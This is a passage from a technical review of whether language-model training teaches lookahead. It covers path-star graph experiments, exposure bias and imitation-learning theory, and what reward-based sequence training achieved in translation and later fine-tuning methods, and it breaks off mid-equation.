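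On a path-star graph with two arms, the method reached 100% accuracy, compared with 50% for next-token training. Adding reversed copies of the texts to next-token training gave only 49%. Reversal had worked for Bachmann and Nagarajan because their networks also wrote the answer in reverse. Apparently, learning to write the path backwards doesn't by itself teach a network to work it out backwards before writing it forwards.

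But predicting in any order is harder to learn, and the gains on natural text were smaller. In a test on facts from Wikipedia articles, Kitouni and colleagues trained models with 100 million parameters from scratch. The any-order model answered more of the reversed questions correctly than the next-token model did (7.9% vs. 4.3%), but fewer of the forward questions (11% vs. 14%).

Diffusion language models, which are trained in a related way, start with hidden text and fill it in over several rounds, not necessarily from left to right. *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026) reports that standard models of this kind reach near-perfect accuracy on graphs with five arms and a path length of five. It also reports that only fill-in orders running from the goal back towards the start gave a reliable learning signal, which fits the account of why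 ordinary left-to-right training fails.

### Putting the future into the text

Thankaraj and colleagues kept the usual architecture and teacher forcing but rearranged the training text. In half of the examples, they copied a later part of the path and inserted it between two markers immediately after the start node. For the example graph, the text might contain 17, then the marked subgoal 8, and then 31, 8, 40. The inserted part never included the first node after the start or the goal.

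This makes the hard decision easier to learn in stages. The model can find 8 by taking one step back from the goal, then find 31 by taking one step back from 8. The table shows the accuracy of the 1-billion-parameter Llama model when the inserted part varied at random between examples.

| Training and generation | 2 arms of 5 | 5 arms of 5 | 20 arms of 5 | 2 arms of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token training | 50% | 20% | 5% | 50% |
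| Inserted goals, ordinary generation | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Inserted goals, model writes a subgoal first | 100% | 100% | 100% | 91% |

In the second row, the model wrote the path directly, without a subgoal. Training on the rearranged text had therefore taught it to look ahead internally, at least for arms of five nodes. For arms of ten nodes, it needed to write down part of the plan. After the same training, the 3-billion-parameter Llama model could solve these longer arms without writing a subgoal.

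The method also helped on a less artificial problem, in which a model follows an algorithm for finding groups of nodes that can all reach one another. On the largest graphs, accuracy rose from 27% with next-token training to 48% with inserted goals, and to 51% when the model wrote a subgoal first.

The results for stories were mixed. Thankaraj and colleagues trained models on TinyStories, with some later sentences inserted early as goals, and used GPT-4 to compare the resulting stories with those from an ordinary model given examples in its prompt. When the researchers specified a goal, GPT-4 chose the new model's story 77% of the time. Without a specified goal, it chose the new model's story only 40% of the time. The training made the stories easier to steer, but this comparison gives no evidence that it made the model better at planning stories of its own.

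*Thinking into the Future* (Noci, Bachmann and colleagues, ICLR 2026) trains a model to look ahead without writing out intermediate steps. At selected positions, the model feeds its hidden state back into its input for several steps before it outputs the next token. Training compares the prediction from each step with the true token at the corresponding later position. Noci and colleagues report that this method substantially outperformed both ordinary next-token models and models that don't generate from left to right on mazes, Sudoku and a set of logic questions called ProsQA. The extra steps also give the model more computation before each difficult token, so the benefit may not come entirely from predicting further ahead.

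### Tasks with many right answers

A path-star graph has only one correct path. In *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied tasks with many acceptable answers, where a model should produce new ones instead of repeating its training data. They had in mind activities like inventing a pun, where the writer has to think of the punchline before the set-up.

In one task, the model learns a hidden network of parents and children from examples and has to write two children followed by the parent they share. The parent comes last, but the natural way to invent a new example is to choose the parent first. In another task, the model has to write three nodes that are all connected to one another. In the last two, it writes a scrambled list of connections that, when put in order, must form a line in one task and a circle in the other.

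Nagarajan and colleagues had each model generate many answers and scored it by the fraction that were valid, different from one another and absent from the training data. They fine-tuned Gemma, an open Google model with 2 billion parameters, once with next-token training and once with teacherless training. On all four tasks, the teacherless version produced more new, valid answers and repeated fewer training examples than the next-token version. Diffusion models also compared well with next-token models.

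This failure is much milder than the one on path-star graphs, because next-token training learned the tasks but used its data less efficiently. But the weakness appeared in tasks that need only two tokens of lookahead, and for some of them no reordering of the answer would make next-token prediction easy. Reversing the text, which solves the path-star task, is therefore not a general remedy.

Nagarajan and colleagues also found that part of the difficulty comes from how models make random choices. A model that draws each token at random has to consider many possible plans at once before it writes the first token. The researchers put a random string at the start of each training example and gave the model a new random string when it generated. The model then produced varied and original answers about as well as with ordinary random sampling, even when it always chose its most likely token.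 They conjecture that the string lets the model settle on one plan before it starts writing.

### Where the fault lies

Likelihood itself doesn't cause the path-star failure. Finding the right arm lowers the loss, and the proof that teacher forcing is optimal in principle applies to this task too. Most of the remedies still train the model by likelihood, but they change which tokens it predicts or the input it predicts them from.

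Teacher forcing is part of the cause, since GPT-2 Large learned the task once the researchers hid the true path. But the model also failed when it had to predict only the first node, with no revealed path to copy from. Mixed arm lengths and inserted goals made the task learnable even with teacher forcing.

The main problem is therefore optimisation. Gradient descent has trouble finding a computation with several steps when the only feedback is whether the final result is right. Teacher forcing makes this worse because it lets the model predict the later nodes without practising the intermediate steps. The size of this effect depends on the data, and ordinary text may contain many easier versions of its harder problems. The largest network in these experiments had only 3 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence of where the difficulty begins for current models.

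An outcome reward would not obviously help. If a grader gives 1 to the correct path and 0 to every other answer, the expected reward is the probability of the correct path. Its gradient is the teacher-forcing gradient on that path multiplied by that probability. For any one graph, the reward therefore pushes the model in the same direction as teacher forcing on average, but only a fifth as hard if the model is guessing among five arms. Bachmann and Nagarajan also doubt that a model with no ability to plan could discover the right plan from feedback on its answers. A reward might help more if the model could write out its working before answering, because tracing the path backwards in writing makes the task easy.

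The path-star task is good evidence that training doesn't always produce lookahead, even when the objective favors it. But the task gives little reason to think that lookahead requires an outcome reward. Reversed paths, teacherless training, mixed arm lengths, any-order prediction and inserted goals all overcame the failure on at least some graphs without using a reward.

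## Whether errors accumulate when a model is trained only on true text

In the path-star experiments, teacher forcing failed to teach the models which arm to choose. An older criticism of teacher forcing applies even to a model that predicts true text well. When such a model continues its own text, a mistake may leave it with a prefix unlike anything in the training data, which makes another mistake more likely. This mismatch between the training text and the model's own text is called exposure bias, and people often give it as a reason to train models on their own rollouts. Exposure bias supports the argument about planning only if errors do accumulate and preventing them is related to lookahead.

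### One error in a hundred tokens

Suppose a model picks a wrong token 1% of the time. The chance of at least one wrong token in a text of 200 tokens is

$$
1 - 0.99^{200} \approx 0.87.
$$

This assumes that each token independently has a 1% chance of being wrong. Real mistakes probably cluster, because some texts are harder than others. If one text in ten had an error rate of 10% per token and the rest had none, the average rate would still be 1%, but only about 10% of texts would contain an error.

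The calculation also leaves out exposure bias. In it, the error rate stays at 1% even after a mistake, so the model makes an average of two mistakes in 200 tokens and twenty in 2,000. With exposure bias, the number of mistakes would grow faster than the length of the text.

The AI researcher Yann LeCun has used a version of this calculation to criticise autoregressive models. Miranda (2026), in *Why Energy-Based Models?*, accepts the algebra but questions its assumptions, including that the model can never recover from an error. For example, a model that writes a wrong step in a proof can try again if a proof checker rejects the step. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that a model with accurate next-token predictions may have learned a good plan but fail to carry it out. A program that detects errors and backtracks could still extract the plan from the model.

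### What imitation theory predicts

Before language models became prominent, robotics researchers studied the same problem in imitation learning, where a learner copies an expert's choices. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, trains only on recordings of the expert. Teacher forcing is behaviour cloning in which the situation is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the experts are the people who wrote the training text.

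Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how badly this can go. Suppose the learner errs with probability $\varepsilon$ in the situations the expert meets, and each step costs between 0 and 1. Over $T$ steps, the expected total cost $J$ satisfies

$$
J(\text{learner}) \le J(\text{expert}) + T^2 \varepsilon.
$$

The learner has $T$ chances to make its first mistake, each with a probability of at most $\varepsilon$. After that, it may be in a situation the expert never encountered, where nothing limits its error rate, so it may get all the remaining steps wrong. The first mistake can therefore lead to up to $T$ mistakes in total, which gives a bound of $T^2\varepsilon$ on the expected number. With an error rate of one in 10,000 and 200 steps, the bound is 4 mistakes, compared with 0.02 if errors don't accumulate.

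On some tasks, one error leads to many more. Suppose the correct text repeats one of two symbols, and a model copies the previous symbol correctly 99% of the time. After a slip, it copies the wrong symbol until it slips again. Over 200 symbols, it makes about 76 mistakes on average, compared with two if each slip affected only one symbol. The figure follows from a formula by Kääriäinen, cited in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010).

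The same paper introduced a remedy called DAgger (dataset aggregation). The learner first trains on recordings of the expert. It then acts by itself, and the expert labels each situation it reaches with the right action. The learner retrains on all the data collected so far, and the cycle repeats. If the resulting learner has an error rate of $\varepsilon$ in the situations its own actions lead to, its extra cost is at most $uT\varepsilon$. Here $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert can get back on course within a few steps, $u$ is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to $T$, but if a mistake is irreparable, $u$ can be as large as $T$ and the bound is no better than before.

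Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game. A controller trained only on a human's laps kept falling off the track, and more laps didn't help, because they were nearly all alike and didn't show how to recover from mistakes. After 15 rounds of training with DAgger, the controller never fell off. In a version of Super Mario Bros., behaviour cloning left Mario stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so the recordings never showed what to do right next to one.

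The paper's third task was closer to language. A program read handwritten words letter by letter, using its guess at the previous letter to help identify the next. It got 83.6% of letters right when trained with the true previous letter and 85.5% when trained with DAgger. A program that ignored the previous letter got 82%.

DAgger trains on situations that the learner's own behaviour leads to, each paired with the expert's next action. It doesn't reward an action for its consequences. So when training on a model's own output helps, the benefit doesn't necessarily come from outcome reward.

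### When imitation avoids the problem

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that behaviour cloning can do much better than the quadratic bound suggests if it uses the logarithmic loss, as language models do. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, they proved that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$
J(\text{expert}) - J(\text{learner}) \le \frac{8R \log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.
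$$

Here $J$ is the expected total reward instead of the cost, $R$ is the largest possible total reward, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the learner chooses from, and $n$ is the number of recorded runs. The length of a run doesn't appear in the bound. With a million candidate policies and 15,300 runs, the learner falls short by at most 1% of the largest possible reward, with 99% confidence, however long the runs are.

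This is consistent with Ross and Bagnell, who took the error rate per step as given. Training with the logarithmic loss fits the probabilities of whole runs, so enough recordings limit the chance that the learner departs from the expert anywhere in a run. Longer runs need a lower error rate per step to keep that chance the same, but they also contain more information to learn from.

The result holds only under three conditions. The policies available to the learner must include the expert's. The total reward must have a fixed limit, as it does when a grader gives one score to the whole text. And the learner must share parameters across steps, as a transformer does, or at least the complexity of its policies must not grow with length.

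Language models meet the last of these conditions better than the first, since no real network exactly matches the source of human text. Foster and colleagues show that without an exact match, the guarantee can depend on length again, unless the best available policy matches the expert closely enough over whole runs. Human writers also vary their choices, and for such experts the shortfall shrinks only with the square root of the number of runs. It still doesn't depend on length if the total reward has a fixed limit. But if every step can earn reward, the number of runs needed can grow with the square of the length, even when the learner can consult the expert.

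Foster and colleagues also tested the theory in experiments. Longer runs didn't noticeably increase the learner's shortfall for a simulated walking figure or an Atari game. The shortfall did grow with length in a small language task, where a transformer had to close a series of open brackets in the right order. They attribute this growth to the task, because tracking more brackets takes a more complex policy.

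### Measuring the effect in text

He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, looked for accumulating errors by changing the text that a model had to continue. They gave a transformer trained on Wikipedia the first 20 tokens of an article, followed by 20 to 60 tokens from either the article or the model. The model then wrote another 20 tokens. If errors accumulated, the model should do worse after its own text than after the article's, and the gap should widen as that text got longer.

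Continuing from real text rather than the model's own gave an advantage of at most about 1% on five automatic measures of quality and diversity. The advantage grew from 0.2% to 0.8% on one measure as the text got longer, but stayed flat on the others. For the longest texts, human raters scoring from 0 to 5 gave an average of 3.61 for quality after real text and 3.59 after the model's own. The scores for consistency with the earlier text were 3.93 and 3.80, although flaws in the earlier text may explain some of this gap.

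In a second experiment, He and colleagues trained a small transformer on text from a larger one, so they knew the true next-token probabilities. The small model's predictions were 1% to 3% further from the truth after its own text, by one measure of distance, and this gap didn't grow with length. Shuffling the words of real text increased the distance by almost 90%. But when the original model continued shuffled text, its output gradually improved. The researchers call this self-recovery and suggest that it may prevent errors from accumulating.

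*Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) reached a different conclusion. Arora, El Asri and colleagues had the smallest GPT-2 continue 20,000 passages from Wikipedia, up to 512 tokens. A copy of GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia stood in for the true source of the text. They compared the model's total error on its own text with the total it would have if its error at each step were the same as on real text.

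| How the model chose tokens | Extra error on its own text |
|---|---|
| Always the most likely token | 61% |
| Search over five candidate texts | 70% |
| Ordinary random sampling | 39% |
| Sampling with more randomness | 25% |

Arora and colleagues describe the growth of the total error as nearly quadratic. The extra error multiplied the total by 1.25 to 1.7, far less than the theoretical worst case of a few hundred times over a few hundred tokens. The effect also depended heavily on the decoding method, and GPT-2 often repeated itself under greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token. The model used as a stand-in for the truth was also trained by teacher forcing, so the probabilities it gave to strange or repetitive text may not be reliable.

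The two studies are easier to reconcile than their conclusions suggest, because Arora and colleagues used longer texts and a measure with no upper limit, so a few very bad predictions can raise the average a lot. Standard tests could miss accumulating errors, since they also found that perplexity, the usual measure of how well a model predicts the next token in real text, was only weakly related to the error per token on the model's own text.

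Exposure bias may matter more when the input is unfamiliar. In *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, Wang and Sennrich (2020) trained German-to-English translation models on medical text and tested them on law, computing, film subtitles and the Koran. One model translated a line from the Koran about not listening to those who deny the truth as "Do not drive or use machines." People judged 33% to 35% of the translations from these unfamiliar domains to be hallucinations, meaning English that was at least partly fluent but unrelated to the source, compared with 1% to 2% for medical text.

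To see why, Wang and Sennrich measured the probability that a model gave to each token of the correct translation and of a random medical sentence of the same length. The correct translation had a clearly higher probability only for the first few tokens. After that, the two were about equally likely, so if the model began a medical sentence by mistake, it could easily go on to finish it. Training on whole translations reduced hallucinations from 35% to 29% in one version of the model and from 33% to 26% in another. This suggests that exposure bias partly caused the hallucinations, but most of them remained.

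All of these models are tiny by current standards. Miranda suggests that, with more data, computing power and post-training, large developers have made errors rare enough for models to finish tasks of useful length. As circumstantial evidence, Miranda notes that people had to supervise almost every step a model took in 2022, while long sequences of actions are routine in 2026. To have an even chance of writing 100,000 tokens without an unrecoverable error, a model would have to make only about seven such errors per million tokens. Current models may come close to that on some tasks, or they may make more mistakes and correct them. Either way, their success doesn't show that teacher forcing alone is enough, because post-training has changed them too.

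### Scheduled sampling

If the problem is that a model never sees its own mistakes in training, one remedy is to show it some. Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015) proposed a way to do this in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*. For each token in the training text, the model's next input is randomly either the true token or one the model chose itself. The input is nearly always the true token at first, and the model's own tokens become more common as training goes on. The target is always the next token of the original text.

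The method raised an image-captioning system's BLEU-4 score, which measures overlap with human captions, from 28.8 to 30.6, and it helped the researchers win a captioning competition in 2015. Replacing some true tokens with random words instead of the model's own raised the score to 29.2, so some of the gain may have come from making the model less dependent on its input. Training only on the model's own tokens from the start reduced the score to 11.2.

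Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, found a flaw in the scheduled sampling objective. Suppose the training text says "an accountant", but the model has chosen "a" as the article. The target for the next word is still "accountant", so scheduled sampling trains the model to write "a accountant".

For a text of two tokens, suppose the model already gives the first token the right probabilities and receives the true first token with probability $\epsilon$. The best prediction for the second token is then

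$$
Q(x_2 \mid x_1) = \epsilon\, P(x_2 \mid x_1) + (1-\epsilon)\, P(x_2),
$$

where $P$ is the distribution of the data. The last term is the overall frequency of the second token, whatever came before it. If the model sees its own article half the time, its best noun probabilities are as follows.

| | accountant | bookkeeper | auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| After "an", in the data | 86% | 0% | 14% |
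| After "an", scheduled sampling | 73% | 15% | 12% |
| After "a", in the data | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| After "a", scheduled sampling | 30% | 65% | 5% |

About a fifth of this model's sentences would have the wrong article for their noun, even with unlimited data and a perfect optimiser. Statisticians call a training objective with this flaw inconsistent. When $\epsilon$ reaches zero, the best model under this objective ignores the article completely. Huszár suspects that scheduled sampling worked in practice partly because the researchers stopped training before the model reached this optimum.

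*Professor Forcing* (2016), which proposes another way to bring training closer to generation, accepts Huszár's objection and describes scheduled sampling as closely related to DAgger. But DAgger relies on an expert, who would say that "bookkeeper" should follow the model's own "a", and a fixed text can't provide that answer.

In scheduled sampling, the model trained on its own output, but Samy Bengio and colleagues didn't send gradients back through its choice of token. That choice therefore got no credit for making later tokens easier to predict.

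Huszár offers a different explanation for poor generated text. Likelihood training minimises the KL divergence from the data to the model, which heavily penalises the model for giving real text too little probability. A model that can't match the data exactly will therefore spread its probability widely, including over some bad text. Minimising the divergence in the opposite direction penalises bad output more and missing variety less. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty does this, with the best policy for the reward as its target. It could produce cleaner text than likelihood training even if neither method taught the model to look further ahead.

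### Recovery is not lookahead

A model can recover from mistakes without anticipating later steps, and vice versa. Tianxing He and colleagues point out that a model that picks words by their overall frequency, ignoring the preceding text, has no exposure bias. Its mistakes can't affect its later choices, but it can't plan either. Huszár notes that scheduled sampling may help a model recover from mistakes by teaching it to pay less attention to what it has written.

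A model can also look ahead well on true text without having learned what to do after a mistake. The Mario recordings came from an expert that planned its jumps in advance. A learner could in principle copy those jumps perfectly and still not know what to do when stuck against a wall, even though it would only need to jump, which takes no foresight.

The skills of looking ahead and continuing after a mistake interact, because poor lookahead can cause the first mistake. On a path-star graph, a model that picks the wrong arm gets every later node wrong, even if it follows that arm perfectly. An error count would make this look like severe exposure bias. But practice at continuing from its own mistakes wouldn't help, because no arrows lead back to the right arm, so the model has to look ahead before its first step.

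Evidence that errors accumulate is therefore only indirect evidence about lookahead. Sequence-level training on rollouts could reduce error accumulation and encourage lookahead, because it trains the model on text containing its own mistakes and credits early tokens for later results. An improvement in the finished text isn't enough to tell which effect caused it.

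## What sequence-level training gained in translation, summarisation and later work

Around 2015, researchers began to train neural text generators using scores given to their whole output. They wanted to reduce exposure bias and to fix a mismatch between training and evaluation. Developers trained a translation network to predict one word at a time, but judged its translation by comparing all of it with a human one. The studies below measured only the quality of the output and did not test whether a network looked further ahead after such training.

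### MIXER

Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, used the evaluation metric as the reward. For translations and image captions this was BLEU, which measures overlap with human references. For summaries it was ROUGE-2, the share of the reference's word pairs that appear in the output.

An untrained network can't learn much from such a reward, because almost everything it writes scores close to zero. At each step it in effect chooses among about 10,000 words, while a network trained by likelihood chooses among about 50. Ranzato and colleagues never got REINFORCE to work from a random start. Their method, MIXER (mixed incremental cross-entropy reinforce), therefore starts with likelihood training and gradually switches to the reward, beginning with the last words of the text and working backwards. For a 15-word sentence, the schedule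 might run as follows.

1. Train the network on true text with the usual likelihood loss, also called cross-entropy.
2. Keep teacher forcing for the first 12 words. Let the network write the last three itself, and use REINFORCE to update them according to the score of the whole sentence.
3. After several more passes through the data, keep teacher forcing for only the first nine words and let the network write the last six.
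4. Continue until the network writes the whole sentence and learns only from the reward.

The researchers tested MIXER on writing headlines from the first sentence of a news article, translating TED talk subtitles from German to English, and captioning photographs. They compared it with plain likelihood training, scheduled sampling and a method of their own that fed the network a weighted blend of its most likely words. Gradients can pass back through a blend, so this method gives an earlier output credit for making later words easier to predict. All the networks in the table use greedy decoding, which picks the most likely word at each step.

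| Task | Likelihood | Scheduled sampling | Blended inputs | MIXER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines (ROUGE-2) | 13.01 | 12.18 | 12.78 | 16.22 |
| Translation (BLEU) | 17.74 | 20.12 | 17.77 | 20.73 |
| Captions (BLEU) | 27.8 | 28.16 | 26.42 | 29.16 |

MIXER scored highest on all three tasks, but probably not for the same reason each time. In translation, scheduled sampling achieved about four fifths of MIXER's gain over likelihood, although it trains a network on its own words without crediting those words for what follows. Most of that gain may therefore come from training on imperfect text. Scheduled sampling made headlines worse, so the reward must have mattered more there. Blended inputs did give credit for later predictions, but their only gain was a negligible 0.03 points in translation.

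Some of the gain also came from fitting the metric. Networks trained to maximise ROUGE-2 on headlines scored 5.80 on BLEU, compared with 8.16 for the network trained on likelihood and 9.32 for one trained on BLEU. If the reward had mainly taught the networks to look ahead, we would expect both ROUGE-2 and BLEU to rise.

### Minimum risk training and a critic

MIXER updates the network from a single attempt at each sentence. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2015), in *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation*, instead compared up to 100 sampled translations of the same sentence, together with the human reference. If $S$ is this set and $\Delta(y)$ is the loss of translation $y$, usually its BLEU score with the sign reversed, training minimises

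$$
\sum_{y \in S} Q(y)\,\Delta(y), \qquad Q(y) = \frac{P_\theta(y \mid x)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{y' \in S} P_\theta(y' \mid x)^{\alpha}}.
$$

The network can lower this sum only by shifting probability from the worse translations in the set to the better ones. Shen and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.005, which makes the weights almost equal. If the network assigns one translation a million times the probability of another, the first gets only about 7% more weight, so good translations can have a substantial influence even when their probability is low.

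Minimum risk training raised BLEU by up to 7.2 points on Chinese–English test sets, compared with about 1.4 on English–French and 1.6 on English–German. Two people compared Chinese–English translations of 100 sentences without knowing which system had produced them. One preferred minimum risk training in 54% of cases and likelihood training in 22%. The other preferred them in 53% and 25% of cases, respectively.

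Shen and colleagues suggest that the method makes translations more consistent across a sentence. In their example, the source mentions a Chinese expert and two Senate policy assistants. The network trained on likelihood used "chinese" twice and left out the Senate, while the one trained with their method got both right. This single example is the closest they come to evidence about lookahead. Keeping track of what the translation has already covered would fix the error just as well as anticipating what comes next.

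Bahdanau, Brakel and colleagues (2016), in *An Actor-Critic Algorithm for Sequence Prediction*, made the forecast of later results explicit. They trained a second network, the critic, to estimate the value of each candidate word $a$ after a partial translation $s$:

$$
Q(a \mid s) = \mathbb{E}\left[R \mid s, a\right]
$$

This is the average score the translation would get if the first network, the actor, wrote $a$ and then continued as usual. The actor then learns to give more probability to words with a high value. Because the critic rates every candidate, the actor can learn about words it didn't choose.

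The critic has to look ahead, but it is used only during training and, unlike the actor, it reads the human reference translation. Bahdanau and colleagues didn't test whether the actor learns to make similar forecasts from the source sentence or learns simpler habits that score well.

On German–English subtitles, the actor-critic method raised BLEU from 19.33 to 21.66 with greedy decoding. REINFORCE reached 22.24 when it used the critic's estimates as its baseline. Bahdanau and colleagues noticed that training on the network's own output improved scores on new sentences but slowed or even reversed progress on the training sentences. They think the sampled text acts as extra, more varied training data. That would improve translations even if the network looked no further ahead.

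They tried to rule out overfitting by using a task with practically unlimited data, restoring sentences in which some letters had been replaced at random. On 30-character texts with half of the letters replaced, training with the reward lowered the error rate from 40.9% to 37.0%. The reward therefore helped even when data were plentiful, but the error rate is also a measure of output quality.

### The dispute over what the reward taught

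Google tried rewards on a much stronger translation system, described in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016). Google first trained the network by likelihood until it stopped improving, then optimised a mixture of likelihood and a sentence-level score similar to BLEU. The extra training raised BLEU from 38.95 to 39.92 on English–French, but lowered it slightly on English–German, from 24.67 to 24.60.

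Human raters saw no improvement from reward training. The engineers combined eight English–French networks and had people rate translations of 500 sentences on a scale from 0 to 6. Reward training raised the combination's BLEU score from 40.35 to 41.16, but the average rating went from 4.46 to 4.44. Human translations got 4.82. The engineers thought the sample might be too small to show such a modest gain, or that BLEU might not match what people value. They left reinforcement learning out of their later experiments on Google's production data.

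This is consistent with the preference that Shen and colleagues found, since their network gained several BLEU points on Chinese–English and Google's gained less than one. It shows that readers can miss a small gain in BLEU.

In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) questioned whether the networks were learning from the reward at all. They trained a German–English network with REINFORCE on BLEU, which raised its score from 30.31 to 30.73. When they repeated the training with a reward of 1 for every translation, the score rose to 30.72.

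They suspect that both gains came from a sharper distribution, in which the most likely words become even more likely. With a constant reward, the average update is zero, but each individual update makes the sampled word more probable, and the network mostly samples words that already have high probability. Unlikely words produce larger updates when they are sampled, which balances the average, but a short training run may contain few such samples.

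Choshen and colleagues also simulated how long it takes to promote a better word. They gave the best word a reward of 2, the ten words that started out most likely a reward of 1, and all other words no reward. Within 100,000 updates, the best word became the network's first choice only if it had started in second place. If it started below fourth place, its probability hardly moved even after a million updates. In the real network, the correct word was in fourth place or lower in about half the cases where it wasn't already first.

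These simulations involve only a single word, so they can't settle any question about planning. The theoretical analysis also assumes that the reward for a word doesn't depend on later words, which removes the incentive to look ahead. The translation experiment did reward words based on their likely completions, but it measured only BLEU and the ranking of words.

The paper also proves that minimum risk training doesn't maximise the expected reward. In its counterexample, the expected reward is highest when a parameter equals 0.25, but minimum risk training settles at about 0.295. This lowers the expected reward only from 0.5625 to about 0.5605, so the flaw is compatible with the method's good results in practice.

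Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, repeated the comparison in two situations. In one, the network had learned from the same TED subtitles used for reward training. In the other, it had learned from a different collection, WMT15, and had to adapt to the subtitles. The table gives BLEU on new subtitles.

| Further training on subtitles | Had learned from subtitles | Had learned from WMT15 |
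|---|---|---|
| None | 34.12 | 20.35 |
| Constant reward | 34.13 | 20.35 |
| BLEU reward | 34.24 | 22.62 |
| BLEU reward minus the average reward | 34.40 | 24.53 |
| Minimum risk training | 34.68 | 27.08 |
| Likelihood on human translations | – | 29.38 |

A constant reward produced almost no improvement in either situation. In the adaptation test it sharpened the distribution more than any of the informative rewards did, so sharpness can't explain the gains from those rewards. Kiegeland and Kreutzer also found that subtracting the average reward helped, whereas in the experiments of Choshen and colleagues, subtracting a baseline had stopped the network from learning.

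I find no reason to dismiss either set of results.

Choshen and colleagues used a network with little left to learn from its reward, as in the middle column, where every gain is small. The reward made a clear difference once the network had something new to learn. Even then, ordinary likelihood training on human translations did best, but it had more information, because the reward-trained networks never saw the reference translations. Kiegeland and Kreutzer conclude that rewards are most useful where people can judge translations but no references exist. Their experiments show that the networks learned from the reward, but don't test whether they learned to look ahead.

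### A clue from beam search

These translation studies come closest to providing evidence about lookahead when they compare greedy decoding with beam search. Beam search extends several partial translations at once and keeps those with the highest total probability. It can drop a translation that starts well but continues badly, so it adds some lookahead from outside the network.

Reward training nearly always helped greedy decoding more. The table gives the gain in BLEU over likelihood training.

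| Experiment | Gain with greedy decoding | Gain with beam search |
|---|---|---|
| German–English, REINFORCE (Bahdanau and colleagues) | 1.6 | −0.1 |
| German–English, actor-critic (Bahdanau and colleagues) | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| English–French, actor-critic plus likelihood (Bahdanau and colleagues) | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| German–English subtitles, minimum risk (Kiegeland and Kreutzer) | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Adapting from WMT15, minimum risk (Kiegeland and Kreutzer) | 7.2 | 6.7 |

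We would expect this if reward training had taught the networks to account for later words when choosing early ones, leaving less for beam search to improve. But a sharper distribution would have a similar effect, because beam search has few likely alternatives to explore when a network gives nearly all its probability to one word at each step. The studies don't separate these explanations.

### Rollouts without a task reward

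Switching to reinforcement learning means that a model trains on its own rollouts and towards a task reward. Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026), in *Matching Features, Not Tokens*, kept the rollouts but replaced the task reward with a measure of resemblance to real text. They call the method energy-based fine-tuning.

The model reads the beginning of a real text and writes several continuations, each only eight tokens long. A frozen copy of the original model turns each continuation, and the real one, into a long list of numbers, $\phi$, that represents its content. Continuation $\hat{y}_j$ out of $n$ then earns the reward

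$$
r_j = 2\,\phi(\hat{y}_j)\cdot\phi(y) - \frac{2}{n-1}\sum_{k \neq j} \phi(\hat{y}_j)\cdot\phi(\hat{y}_k),
$$

where $y$ is the real continuation. The first part rewards similarity to the real text, and the second penalises similarity to the model's other attempts. A policy gradient update follows.

The accountant sentence shows how this differs from a grader's reward. If every continuation has its own feature, the average reward for a continuation is twice the difference between its share of the data and its share of the model's output. Suppose "a bookkeeper", "an accountant" and "an auditor" make up 30%, 60% and 10% of the data, but 50%, 40% and 10% of the model's output. Their average rewards are then −0.4, 0.4 and 0. All three are zero once the model's shares match the data.

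With features this detailed, the best model is therefore the same as under likelihood training. Training gives the article credit for the noun that follows, but it doesn't reward producing any noun more often than it appears in the data. Training on rollouts therefore rewards a model for steering towards particular outcomes only if the reward is higher for some outcomes than for others.

Jelassi and colleagues compared the methods on programming problems, using a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. The verifiable reward was based on whether the code passed its tests. The last column gives results for a model that had supervised training before training with the verifiable reward.

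| | Supervised | Energy-based | Verifiable reward | Supervised, then verifiable reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved with greedy decoding | 48.3% | 54.8% | 53.5% | 52.4% |
| Solved in one sampled attempt | 45.5% | 51.0% | 51.0% | 52.9% |
| Solved in at least one of 16 attempts | 72.8% | 77.1% | 75.2% | 74.9% |
| Loss on held-out text | 0.289 | 0.207 | 0.774 | 0.389 |

Energy-based fine-tuning roughly matched the verifiable reward without running any tests. Its credit through emitted tokens reached back at most seven tokens, while the verifiable reward credited every token for the whole program's test results. The gains on these problems apparently didn't depend on credit from distant results. Gains on harder problems might, and the study tested no model larger than 7 billion parameters.

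The lower loss on held-out text is surprising, because supervised training minimises exactly this loss. *Energy-Based Fine-Tuning* (Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues, 2026), a blog post about the method, points out that real models never reach the likelihood optimum. The difference must then lie in how well each method learns from limited data and training. All methods made two passes through the data, but generating rollouts takes extra computation, so the comparison somewhat favours the energy-based method.

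In translation, the results again depended on the metric. Training on a BLEU reward after supervised training gave the best BLEU score with greedy decoding, 19.5 against 18.5 for the energy-based method, which also started from supervised training. On COMET, another measure of translation quality, the energy-based method scored higher, 0.734 against 0.724. The study measured accuracy, loss and resemblance to real text, none of which measures how far ahead a model looks.

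### Likelihood as the reward

Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, went the other way and turned likelihood into a reward. The model reads a question $p$ and writes out its reasoning, $z$. The reward is the log-probability that it then gives to a reference answer, $a^*$. Because this reward depends on the model's own parameters, its gradient has an extra term that the basic policy gradient lacks:

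$$
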